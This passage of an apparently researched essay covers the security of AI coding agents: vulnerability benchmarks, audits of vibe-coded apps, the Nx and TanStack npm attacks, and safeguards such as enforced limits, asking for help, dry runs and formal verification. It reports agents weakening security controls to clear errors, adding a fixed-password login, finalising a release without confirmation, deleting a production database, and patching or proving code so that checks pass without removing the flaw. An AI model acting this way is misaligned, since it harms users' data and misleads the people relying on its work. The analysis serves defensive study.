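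Models have improved a lot since Endor Labs tested Opus 4.5 in February 2026, but more than half of the best model's working solutions still contained the flaw. Haynes describes the two newest models in the table as a step change from about 30% to about 42%, but the older Opus 5 had already reached 44%. Fable 5.1 overtook Opus 5 by writing more working code, but the secure share of that code didn't rise.

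Haynes also argues that reviewing the code would cost far more than generating it. Running Fable 5.1 on the whole test cost $672 and produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. A reviewer would have to read all 156 to find the secure ones, which would cost $7,800 at half an hour each and $100 an hour. Endor Labs benefits if customers find manual review too expensive, but the arithmetic is fair if each solution does take half an hour to review.

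A later result casts some doubt on all these scores. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from its training. The drop in working code from 87.2% to 64.8% may therefore be weak evidence about the model's ability. Any test built from published fixes has this problem, which grows as models memorise more.

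The security company Veracode reports much less progress. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models over four years. The best of the 11 newly tested models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time. This doesn't contradict Endor Labs' results, because an average that includes many older and weaker models can stay flat while the best ones improve. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 had taken the lead and that progress was slow.

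### Flaws that reached real projects

Benchmarks show what agents write when researchers choose the task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of agents and people in ordinary work. The team collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs, which record whether the agent or the human wrote each line. They ran a scanner on each project before and after every commit and counted the new security warnings.

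| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The agent, at least 99% of it | 0.47 | 0.08 |

At these rates, 10,000 lines of code from an agent would add about five new warnings, compared with about one for the same amount from a person. The rate for code that people and agents wrote together is encouragingly close to the human rate, which is consistent with developers catching flaws when they stay involved. But the work developers hand over entirely may be of a different kind, such as web pages that accept input from strangers, where a scanner has more to find. A scanner's warning is also not a confirmed vulnerability.

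The third kind of session, in which a person leaves nearly all the code to the agent, is often called vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues found that vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 finished web applications, chosen at random from 984 publicly accessible ones that Claude Code or the app-building platform Lovable had written almost entirely. AI auditors produced the initial reports, a validation agent discarded those it could not support, and two researchers had to agree that each remaining flaw was exploitable. The researchers confirmed 1,186 flaws, rating about two thirds of them high or critical in severity, and only 18 of the 200 applications had no confirmed flaws.

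Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the 91% has no human baseline. A thorough audit of small websites that people built in a week might also find flaws in most of them. Deng and colleagues found 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines, close to the rate for agents in the SWE-chat data, but the methods differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files attributed to AI in public projects, in which 12.1% of files had at least one detectable weakness. The typical application that Deng, Fan and Meng collected has about 100 files, so at that rate about 12 of them would have a weakness.

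Agents also leak secrets into public code. According to IBM, a 2026 report by the security company GitGuardian found that commits made with Claude Code exposed passwords and keys more than twice as often as human-only commits.

### Where the flaws came from

In some of the 200 applications, the agent had left a note about the flaw. In the code for one login page, it wrote a comment that password verification should be added later. Nobody added it, and the deployed page logged in anyone who entered a registered email address. Deng and colleagues traced 50 flaws to forgotten tasks like this one and rated 90% of them high or critical.

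Agents introduced another 100 flaws by weakening a security control to make a visible error go away. For example, when a log-in service kept returning errors, one agent added a second way to log in that used a fixed password. Nine flaws resulted from what the user had asked for. In one project, the written instructions called for publishing an API key disguised with a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the agent complied.

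The largest group, 752 flaws, arose because neither the user nor the agent recognised what security required. Adding a missing requirement after each failure works less well for these flaws, because the owner of a leaking application, unlike the owner of a deleted database, may never learn that something went wrong, let alone which requirement was missing.

### Two applications that exposed users' data

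Lovable reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. Many of these applications keep their data in an online database, where rules control which rows each visitor can read. The vulnerability record CVE-2025-48757 describes sites generated by Lovable whose rules were too weak, so people who had not logged in could read other users' data. Deng and colleagues note that the record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

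The same mistake can recur across sites because one product generated them all. A platform can improve the rules it writes for new sites in a single release, but each existing site has its own database, and somebody has to correct its rules too. Many site owners chose the platform because they aren't programmers, so correcting the existing sites could take a long time.

The second case is a healthcare provider's platform that Deng and colleagues found during their audit. It exposed a large volume of customer information because it didn't properly check who was requesting it. Another flaw would have let an outsider take full control of its server. Even after fixing both flaws, the provider would need to know whether anyone had exploited them before the researchers found them. Access logs might show this, but 28.5% of the audited applications had flaws in their security logging, so some owners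 may have no way to find out whose data leaked or when.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar starts with published security flaws. For each flaw, it works back from the commit that fixed it to the one that introduced it, and looks for marks that AI tools leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. A language model then checks whether that earlier commit caused the flaw.

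By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had listed 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them high or critical. It had scanned 46,831 advisories (public notices of flaws), but it could only find these vulnerabilities in the 24% that had a traceable fix. The 78 are about 0.7% of that smaller group.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six cases in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Wider use of agents presumably explains part of the rise, and the project has no comparable rate for human-written code. A single program can also greatly affect the count. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's page concerned OpenClaw, an AI assistant.

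The total is almost certainly too low, because the Radar can't detect an AI tool's involvement once somebody has removed its marks, and it doesn't cover closed-source software. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* adds that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot account for most of the cases partly because they leave the clearest marks, so the list is a poor guide to which tool is safest.

*AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 54 of 55 vulnerabilities published from one GitHub repository were invented by AI but still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. The Radar should be less affected by such entries because it works back from real fixes, but a simple count of published vulnerabilities would include them.

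### How a package registry spreads a release

A package is a piece of software that other programs reuse, so a flaw in one can affect thousands of companies, while a flaw in the shop's order page affects only the shop's customers. A registry is a public service that stores packages for download. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The shop's website might use 20 packages directly, and those might use several hundred more, so the shop runs code written by people it doesn't know.

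Developers often specify a range of versions for a package, such as anything from 2.1 up to 3.0. When the package's maintainer publishes version 2.4, the next installation may select it without anyone deciding to upgrade. A lock file, which records the exact versions in use, prevents this until somebody updates it. Many packages also run a script during installation, so a malicious script can copy the passwords on a machine before anybody starts the program.

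A package registry can withdraw a bad version to stop new downloads, but it can't delete copies already on laptops and servers, in saved server images or in some companies' private mirrors. Withdrawal also doesn't secure passwords that the package has already sent elsewhere.

A malicious version of a popular package can spread quickly. One TanStack package for building websites had about 12.7 million downloads a week, or roughly 75,600 an hour. Most downloads come from automated systems, and many request an older version. If only 1% of downloads were of the newest release, a malicious version would still be installed about 756 times an hour.

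Coding agents add to this risk. An agent asked to add a calendar to the delivery page may install a package whose author the user never chose, and the user just sees a working calendar. Deng and colleagues found supply-chain weaknesses in 28% of the applications they audited.

An agent may also try to install a package that doesn't exist, because language models sometimes invent plausible names. The installation then fails and the agent tries something else, so the mistake is usually harmless. But anyone can register an unused name on a public registry. If a model tends to invent the same name for many users, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. The installation will then succeed, and no error will reveal the mistake.

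The most serious risk comes from agents that can publish. A package maintainer may let an agent prepare releases, which requires giving it a publishing token or control over an automated process that has one. In one of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, an agent finalised a release without confirmation. Deleting an owner's database harms the owner and their customers, but a bad release goes to everyone who installs it, and the publisher may not know who they are.

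### Nx, August 2025

The attacker who obtained Nx's publishing token put malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm on 26 August 2025. Nx's *S1ngularity* says that the publishing continued for four hours. The packages searched every machine that installed them for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, they also used AI command-line tools that developers had already installed, including Claude and Gemini, to help them search.

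The packages uploaded what they found to new public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts, so anyone who knew what to search for could read the secrets. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack inside the credential leak* counted 1,346 of these repositories and found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of them.

Withdrawing the malicious package did little at first to stop the leaks. The leaks GitGuardian counted ran from 00:32 to 15:36 on 27 August, about 15 hours. The attack on the registry lasted four hours, so secrets were still leaking about 11 hours after it ended. GitGuardian concluded that developers were still using the package.

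GitHub started disabling the repositories at 9:00 UTC that day, and by the afternoon its search showed only about ten of them. GitGuardian could still count the rest because it had its own records. A thief could have kept copies just as easily.

On 28 and 29 August, an attacker used the stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* reports that this second wave affected more than 400 users and organisations and over 5,500 repositories. It also cites Wiz's finding that about 90% of the more than 1,000 leaked GitHub tokens still worked. Their owners could have disabled them in minutes, but first had to learn they were affected.

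About three weeks after the Nx attack, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected more npm packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* says that the program used tokens stolen in the Nx attack that nobody had replaced, and that the same group was believed to be responsible. By then, the malicious Nx packages had been gone from npm for weeks.

Nx now requires a person to approve every release. It has also adopted npm's Trusted Publishers system, which lets an approved automated process publish releases without a long-lived token that could be stolen.

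### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source packages that many websites use. At about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package. Backlist's *Supply-chain compromise hits 42 TanStack npm packages* (2026) reproduces the security notice that TanStack issued the same day.

The attackers took control of TanStack's own release process while it was running, rather than stealing an npm password, so the bad versions arrived through the legitimate route, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm*. Removing the stored token, as Nx had done, wouldn't by itself prevent such an attack, though a person who had to approve each release might have noticed two unexpected ones within six minutes.

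The malicious code then spread by itself to other developers' packages. By 12 May it had reached at least 169 packages and 373 versions on npm and PyPI, according to security companies' counts given in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). These included packages from the French AI company Mistral and 65 from the automation company UiPath. The companies' totals differed and were still changing. Withdrawing the original 84 versions would have left more than three quarters of the known malicious versions in place.

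OpenAI was among the companies affected. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers compromised two employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, published on 13 May 2026, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or altered its software.

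The affected repositories also held signing material, which computers use to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. Someone with a working copy might be able to pass off a fake application as genuine. VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit* reports that OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, began replacing its certificates, and worked with platform providers to block approval of new software signed with the old ones. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials.

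The new certificates only help people who have updated their applications, so OpenAI asked everyone who used its Mac applications to update by 12 June, 32 days after the malicious packages appeared. That is a long cleanup for an incident involving two laptops at a company with a professional security team. A small firm would probably have struggled to list which credentials an infected laptop could reach.

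"No evidence" of misuse is also weaker than proof that none occurred, and OpenAI was reporting on itself. But OpenAI replaced the certificates anyway, so it did not have to rely on that finding.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

AI could make exposure more dangerous by helping attackers, or shorten it by helping the people who find and fix flaws. The evidence that it helps attackers is stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. It found a large improvement in turning known flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

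Epoch AI was less sure whether the model had made finding flaws much easier. Published discoveries had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search, and more money would have produced more discoveries with older models too.

People who used the model for defence reported benefits. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that it scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff discard false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still needed people to direct the work and check the results.

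Agents are also writing more of the fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examined published security advisories and found 469 linked to AI agents, including 448 with direct evidence that an agent had contributed to the fix. Two date from 2024, 36 from 2025 and 431 from the first nine months of 2026. The total is several times the Radar's 78 flaws introduced by AI, but the Radar's list ends six months earlier, and an agent's contribution to a fix is easier to detect than the source of an old flaw.

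Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws under varied conditions. Both models rarely produced a complete fix without changing the program's other behaviour. They often closed only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. These six difficult flaws don't represent ordinary ones, and newer models have come out since. A partial fix may be worse than a late one if people stop looking for the remaining problems.

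Even good patches may not help if people are slow to install them. Attackers can study a published patch to learn what flaw it fixes, then try to exploit that flaw before people update. The invented figures below show how AI could shorten exposure time and still leave systems at greater risk.

| Days | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 60 | 10 |
| Patch | 5 | 1 |
| Adoption by the last system | 30 | 30 |
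| Exposure time | 95 | 41 |
| From the patch's release to a working attack | 20 | 1 |
| Period when an attack exists and some systems remain unpatched | 10 | 29 |

Exposure time falls by more than half, but the dangerous period almost triples. The example assumes attackers learn of the flaw from the patch. If they already knew about it, finding it 50 days sooner would matter far more, and defenders would clearly gain.

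Agents could also speed up adoption by installing updates as soon as they appear. This would fix ordinary flaws sooner but increase the danger from malicious packages. The attack on Nx's packages lasted four hours, so a company that waited a day before installing any new version would probably have escaped it, though the wait would also have delayed every security fix by a day.

If a team installs security fixes at once and delays everything else, an agent has to decide which releases are really security fixes, and an attacker can describe a malicious version as one. Constantin says coding agents are the ones likely to fall for the 54 invented vulnerabilities, since an agent that trusts the official database may rush to fix a flaw that never existed.

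## Which specification practices still work when an error is final

People who specify work for coding agents commonly write down what is forbidden, have the agent ask when the intent is unclear, review its plan before it runs, and add the missing requirement after each failure. These practices come mostly from ordinary programming, where a bad attempt wastes an hour and the next can improve on it. On a live system, an error may be permanent, so any of these practices may have to work the first time.

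### Written rules and enforced limits

A written rule takes almost no effort to write and can make a large difference. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, ruling out the internet more explicitly cut GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets from 12% of runs to 0.4%. Rules can also cover things that permission settings can't. The shop can tell its agent not to send special offers to a customer in the middle of a complaint, but email services don't have a permission for that.

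However, a rule prevents an error only if the agent still has it in context, recognizes that it applies and follows it. An enforced limit works even when the agent does none of these. The domain-only token that Crane later demanded would have blocked the PocketOS deletion regardless of what the agent assumed about the volume.

Enforced limits have weaknesses too. Someone has to anticipate the dangerous operation, and a limit that blocks deletions also blocks the ones the company wants. It therefore makes sense to enforce limits on irreversible actions and leave matters of judgement to written rules. A failure rate of 0.4% would be excellent for a rule about date formats, but for a rule against deleting customer databases, it would mean losing four databases for every thousand times an agent would otherwise have deleted one.

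### One rule against every irreversible change

Any list of forbidden actions will leave some out, so researchers have looked for a single rule that covers them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed one for agents that learn from rewards. At each step, the agent receives its reward for the task minus a penalty:

reward − β × d

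Here d measures how far the agent's action has changed the world from a baseline, and β sets how heavily such changes count. The baseline is the state the world would have been in if the agent had done nothing at that step. If x is the actual state and b is the baseline, relative reachability defines d as

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(b; s) measures how easily the agent could get from b to s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach s and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the action has put out of reach.

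Suppose the shop's database has two tables, orders and delivery notes, with no backup of either. It has four possible states: both tables, orders only, notes only, or neither. An agent that starts with both tables can reach all four. If it deletes the notes, it can no longer reach the two states that include them, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. If it deletes both tables at once, it can reach only "neither", so d is 3/4, or 0.75. If the agent could restore any table from a backup, d would be zero. With β set to 30, the penalty for deleting the notes is 15 points, so the agent won't delete them for a tidying-up reward of 10.

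A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It would be at its maximum whether the agent lost one table or both, so an agent that has to do something irreversible would have no reason to limit the damage. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simpler penalty, it pushed the box into a corner, where the box was permanently stuck, but with relative reachability it took a longer path that avoided this.

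Relative reachability can still undercount damage. In a database with ten tables, deleting the first puts half of all possible states out of reach, but deleting the tenth removes only one state in 1,024. An agent that had already deleted nine tables would receive almost no penalty for deleting the last, even if that table held the customers' orders. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. That would help, but someone would then have to specify what people value, which a general rule was supposed to avoid.

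A more basic objection is that people often want irreversible things done. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The law may likewise require the shop to permanently erase a former customer's records. The researchers answer that a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. If erasing the records earns 50 points and carries a penalty of 15, the agent erases them.

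This works only if the rewards and β are right. For each task, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designers wanted. Each agent also practised for 10,000 rounds, and everything it broke was restored before the next round. The shop could tune an agent this way on a copy of its database, but not on the only live one.

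The choice of baseline matters too. When the researchers compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. The shop's agent might similarly stop customers from closing their accounts. Comparing each step with doing nothing avoids this, but doing nothing can cause harm too. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it wouldn't be penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway.

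Nobody can calculate the exact measure for a real system, because it depends on every pair of states. Twenty tables that are each either present or deleted have about a million states and a trillion pairs, even ignoring their contents. The five classes in *Can You Undo It?* are a much cruder version of the same idea, but a company can use them. Both depend on the agent or its software knowing which system it is changing, because an agent that mistakes production for a disposable copy will calculate a penalty of zero.

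### What theory says about asking for help

An agent that can't tell whether an action is safe can ask somebody who can. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise and avoid situations they couldn't get out of, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they got into one. Calling for help afterwards is useful when a person can put the object back, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential email, so an agent has to ask before sending it.

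*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when asking first is enough to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. An agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never learns these chances.

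The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every situation is the product of its chances in each one. If each of 1,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a good average is not enough. The researchers want the agent's overall chance to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of situations.

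To ask less often, the agent has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For some fixed number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

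Even with this assumption, the first result is negative. In the worst case, any agent whose questions to the mentor become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the situations into many groups, so that an answer in one group doesn't help in another. Suppose an agent faces a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 groups, and asks 1,000 questions. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the groups, so there it has to guess between two actions and is wrong about half the time. If L is 1, each wrong guess in the proof's construction adds an average risk of 0.0025%, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

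Questions can safely become rare if the mentor's decisions follow a pattern that an agent could learn under ordinary conditions, where no mistake is final. For example, the mentor might refund any order below some fixed amount. An agent can work out roughly what the amount is from a limited number of answers. If the mentor instead made a separate, unrelated decision for every customer, no number of earlier answers would help with the next one. (The formal conditions limit how complicated the possible patterns are, using measures called VC dimension and Littlestone dimension. With the first, the situations also have to be somewhat random.)

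The agent in the proof mostly follows a standard learning method. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one is.

The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent's actions determine what happens next. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are high for ever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low for ever. Without help, the agent can't tell which is which. Some earlier theories would count an agent in Hell as a success, because every action there is equally bad and so none of its later choices is a mistake. The sequel instead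 compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and may have gone to Heaven.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks questions less and less often, though this decline may be extremely slow. The upper limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows this limit for a million decisions, leaving out constant factors.

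| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Limit on questions | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | About 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | About 934,000 | 93% |

Describing a company's live systems surely takes more than 100 numbers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent there could stop asking about nearly everything. The researchers acknowledge that the limit is weak and that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. But their agent starts out knowing nothing, and they expect that giving it data beforehand could help a lot. A coding agent has already been trained on a lot of text about databases, so it might need to ask far fewer questions, though the proof doesn't cover that case.

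The results also assume a good mentor, who answers every question before the agent acts and follows a consistent policy. The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use the AI at all. The owner of DataTalks.Club saw the agent announce the command that destroyed the courses and let the agent continue, so asking the owner would not have helped.

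### An agent that sees no reason to ask

The proofs assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation and measure perfectly how similar two situations are. The PocketOS agent said it had taken the volume for a staging one, and Pignati notes in *The 9-Second Post-Mortem* that it also admitted it had not verified the token's permissions. If that explanation is right, deleting the volume looked like routine work, so an agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations would not have asked.

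Making the agent more cautious about unfamiliar situations doesn't solve this, because the situation looks familiar. To prevent the error, the agent would have to ask about every deletion, including the hundreds that do involve test disks.

A better solution is to have software check the facts that the agent assumes. Before any deletion, a program could look up which environment the target belongs to and block the deletion if that environment isn't the one named in the task. This works even when the agent has no doubts, but only if somebody has labelled the systems correctly and the agent can't bypass the check.

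### Dry runs and lists of changes

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing anything. Terraform, the tool that removed DataTalks.Club's systems, can produce such a list before it deletes anything. In that case, the list would have included the courses' database as well as the duplicates. The owner might well have stopped on seeing the database's name.

Checking Terraform's list is better than asking the agent what it intends, because the list comes from Terraform's own record of what it manages. The agent would have said it was removing duplicates, which is what it thought it was doing. Railway's staged changes have the same advantage.

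A list shows only what the tool tracks. It may show that a server will be removed but not that three customers' websites depend on it. A correct list can also go out of date. If an agent plans at 14:00 to remove 40 accounts with no orders, some of those customers may have placed an order by the time somebody approves the plan at 16:00. The tool therefore has to check again just before it acts.

A list also doesn't help much when the action is normal but the target is wrong. A dry run of the cleanup that emptied Bruno Lemos's database would have listed the tables to be emptied, just as it would for a test database. Lemos would have had to read the database's address to notice the mistake. In the Supabase case, the preparation itself caused the damage, because Prisma wiped the live database to make a comparison.

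### Why people stop reading

Even a perfect list of calls that need approval is useless if nobody reads the requests. The default policy in *Can You Undo It?* would have required approval for about 22% of calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would send a reviewer 220 requests a day, or 55,000 in a year of 250 working days. If two of those requests are serious mistakes, a reviewer who approves everything without looking will be right 99.996% of the time, and after months of this will have learned that reading the requests is a waste of effort.

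There is some evidence that this happens, since experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval more often than new users do. But that shows only that people stop wanting to be asked, not how carefully they read the requests they still receive.

Asking for approval less often should help. If software could pick out the eight calls in 1,000 that are irreversible, the reviewer would see 2,000 requests a year, and the same two mistakes would make up one in 1,000 of them. Wording matters too. "Permanently delete 31,000 delivery notes from the live database, with no backup?" is hard to approve by accident, whereas "Apply migration 143?" gives the reviewer nothing to judge.

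### Proof before release

Computers can do some of this checking through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with software checking every step of the proof. A test tries only some inputs, but a proof covers all the inputs it was stated for, so it can rule out an error before release.

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the proofs at a billion lines. Software checks the proofs so that people don't have to read them,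 but someone still has to read the statement they prove.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes the best case for formal verification. A language model that writes nonsense in a proof does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would prefer the proven code to handwritten code.

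According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 MB on a simulated computer. This guarantee is valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. It doesn't establish that the libraries are safe in every respect, since a program can run without these errors and still show one customer's address to another.

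The shop could specify that property too, by requiring the page to display each order only to the visitor it belongs to. A test would check a few combinations of visitor and order, while a proof would cover them all and prevent the leak. But somebody has to think of the requirement first. As Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Most of the flaws that Deng, Fan and Meng found in web applications arose because nobody had thought of the relevant requirement.

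AI can write both specifications and proofs, but it can get the specifications wrong. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verified programming, describes a model that wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" when specifying which inputs a program should accept. A proof based on that specification would not have covered one valid case.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a successful check can prove little about a program. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 solve simple programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using a method from earlier research. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. The verifier could confirm that such a program would finish, for example, but not that its answer was right.

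That method wasn't designed to produce full specifications, so the result casts more doubt on the 99.1% figure than on Claude. Vempaty and colleagues also tested a stricter system of their own, in which every proof had to refer to a separate specification. Even then, 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, so a program that always answers 0 will pass.

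Bugs can also lie outside the part of the system that a proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a program with a correctness proof in Lean, another language for checked proofs. Testers ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code, but they still found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. Gunton describes similar gaps in a verification project that specialists announced in October 2025. Some of those gaps became known only later.

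In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. They write for a company that sells verification, so they benefit if that part still needs experts, but the other evidence supports their conclusion. An agent on a live system can meet a proven specification and still do damage. A developer could prove that a test cleanup always empties the database it is given, and Lemos's cleanup would have met that specification.

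### Learning from somebody else's loss

Adding the missing requirement after a failure doesn't help the person who suffered it. Even if PocketOS had banned its agent from deleting volumes when work began the next morning, the rental firms would still have had no bookings. But the lesson can help other people. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects all its customers, and Replit began separating development databases from live ones after Jason Lemkin's loss. In both cases, one customer's accident led to an enforced limit for everybody, which is better than another line in one company's instructions.

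When Tom's Hardware reported Railway's change, it noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no similar announcement.

Learning this way requires losses that are local, visible and reported. PocketOS's loss was local because Railway and its other customers kept operating and could act on what had happened. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, its first serious failure would leave nobody able to act on it. Less extreme failures might also not be local, if thousands of companies use the same model and it fails at all of them in one afternoon.

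People noticed the loss because customers arrived to collect cars and nobody could find their reservations. If someone steals a copy of a database, the original is still there, so the owner may never find out. The slow deterioration that Christiano worries about would be even harder to notice, because there might be no particular day on which anything went wrong. If an AI hid its mistakes, people also couldn't learn from them.

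Crane reported the loss within a day, and public catalogues recorded it. Other failures become known only by accident, as the Kiro outage did when four people spoke to the Financial Times. A company that develops advanced AI may have commercial reasons to keep a dangerous failure quiet, and also good security reasons if describing the failure would show others how to cause it.

Reports also have to identify the cause. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary written by AI, attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* mentions that the agent used a token with overly broad permissions. Someone who read only the OECD summary might look for a more capable agent without knowing to check their tokens' permissions.

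Even a local, visible and reported loss may not lead to any change. Another Railway customer had reported the same kind of deletion eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway knew enough to add the delay then, but added it only after Crane's account attracted worldwide attention.

### Near misses and simulated failures

People can learn from failures before a disaster happens by causing them on purpose in a simulation or by studying near misses. In their sequel, Plaut and colleagues mention a related idea as a subject for future work: someone who survives a bad case of food poisoning becomes more careful about food.

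Simulations can produce thousands of failures without hurting anyone, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests have exposed real weaknesses this way. Simulations are less useful for showing that a rare error won't happen. If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that it destroys a database less than once in 10,000 attempts would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a loss. The result applies to production only if the trials resemble real work and the agent doesn't behave better because it suspects a test.

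Near misses happen in real work, so they avoid the problem of realism. Soft deletion should produce them regularly. Whenever a customer cancels a deletion within Railway's 48-hour window, Railway has a record of what might have been a permanent loss, including which token made the request. If many of those requests came from agents using tokens meant for something else, the delay would give Railway a chance to restrict what those tokens can do before anyone lost data.

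A company can still draw too narrow a lesson from a near miss. Knight Capital fixed the system that had caused a smaller loss in October 2011 but didn't look for other systems with the same weakness, and one of those ruined the company ten months later.
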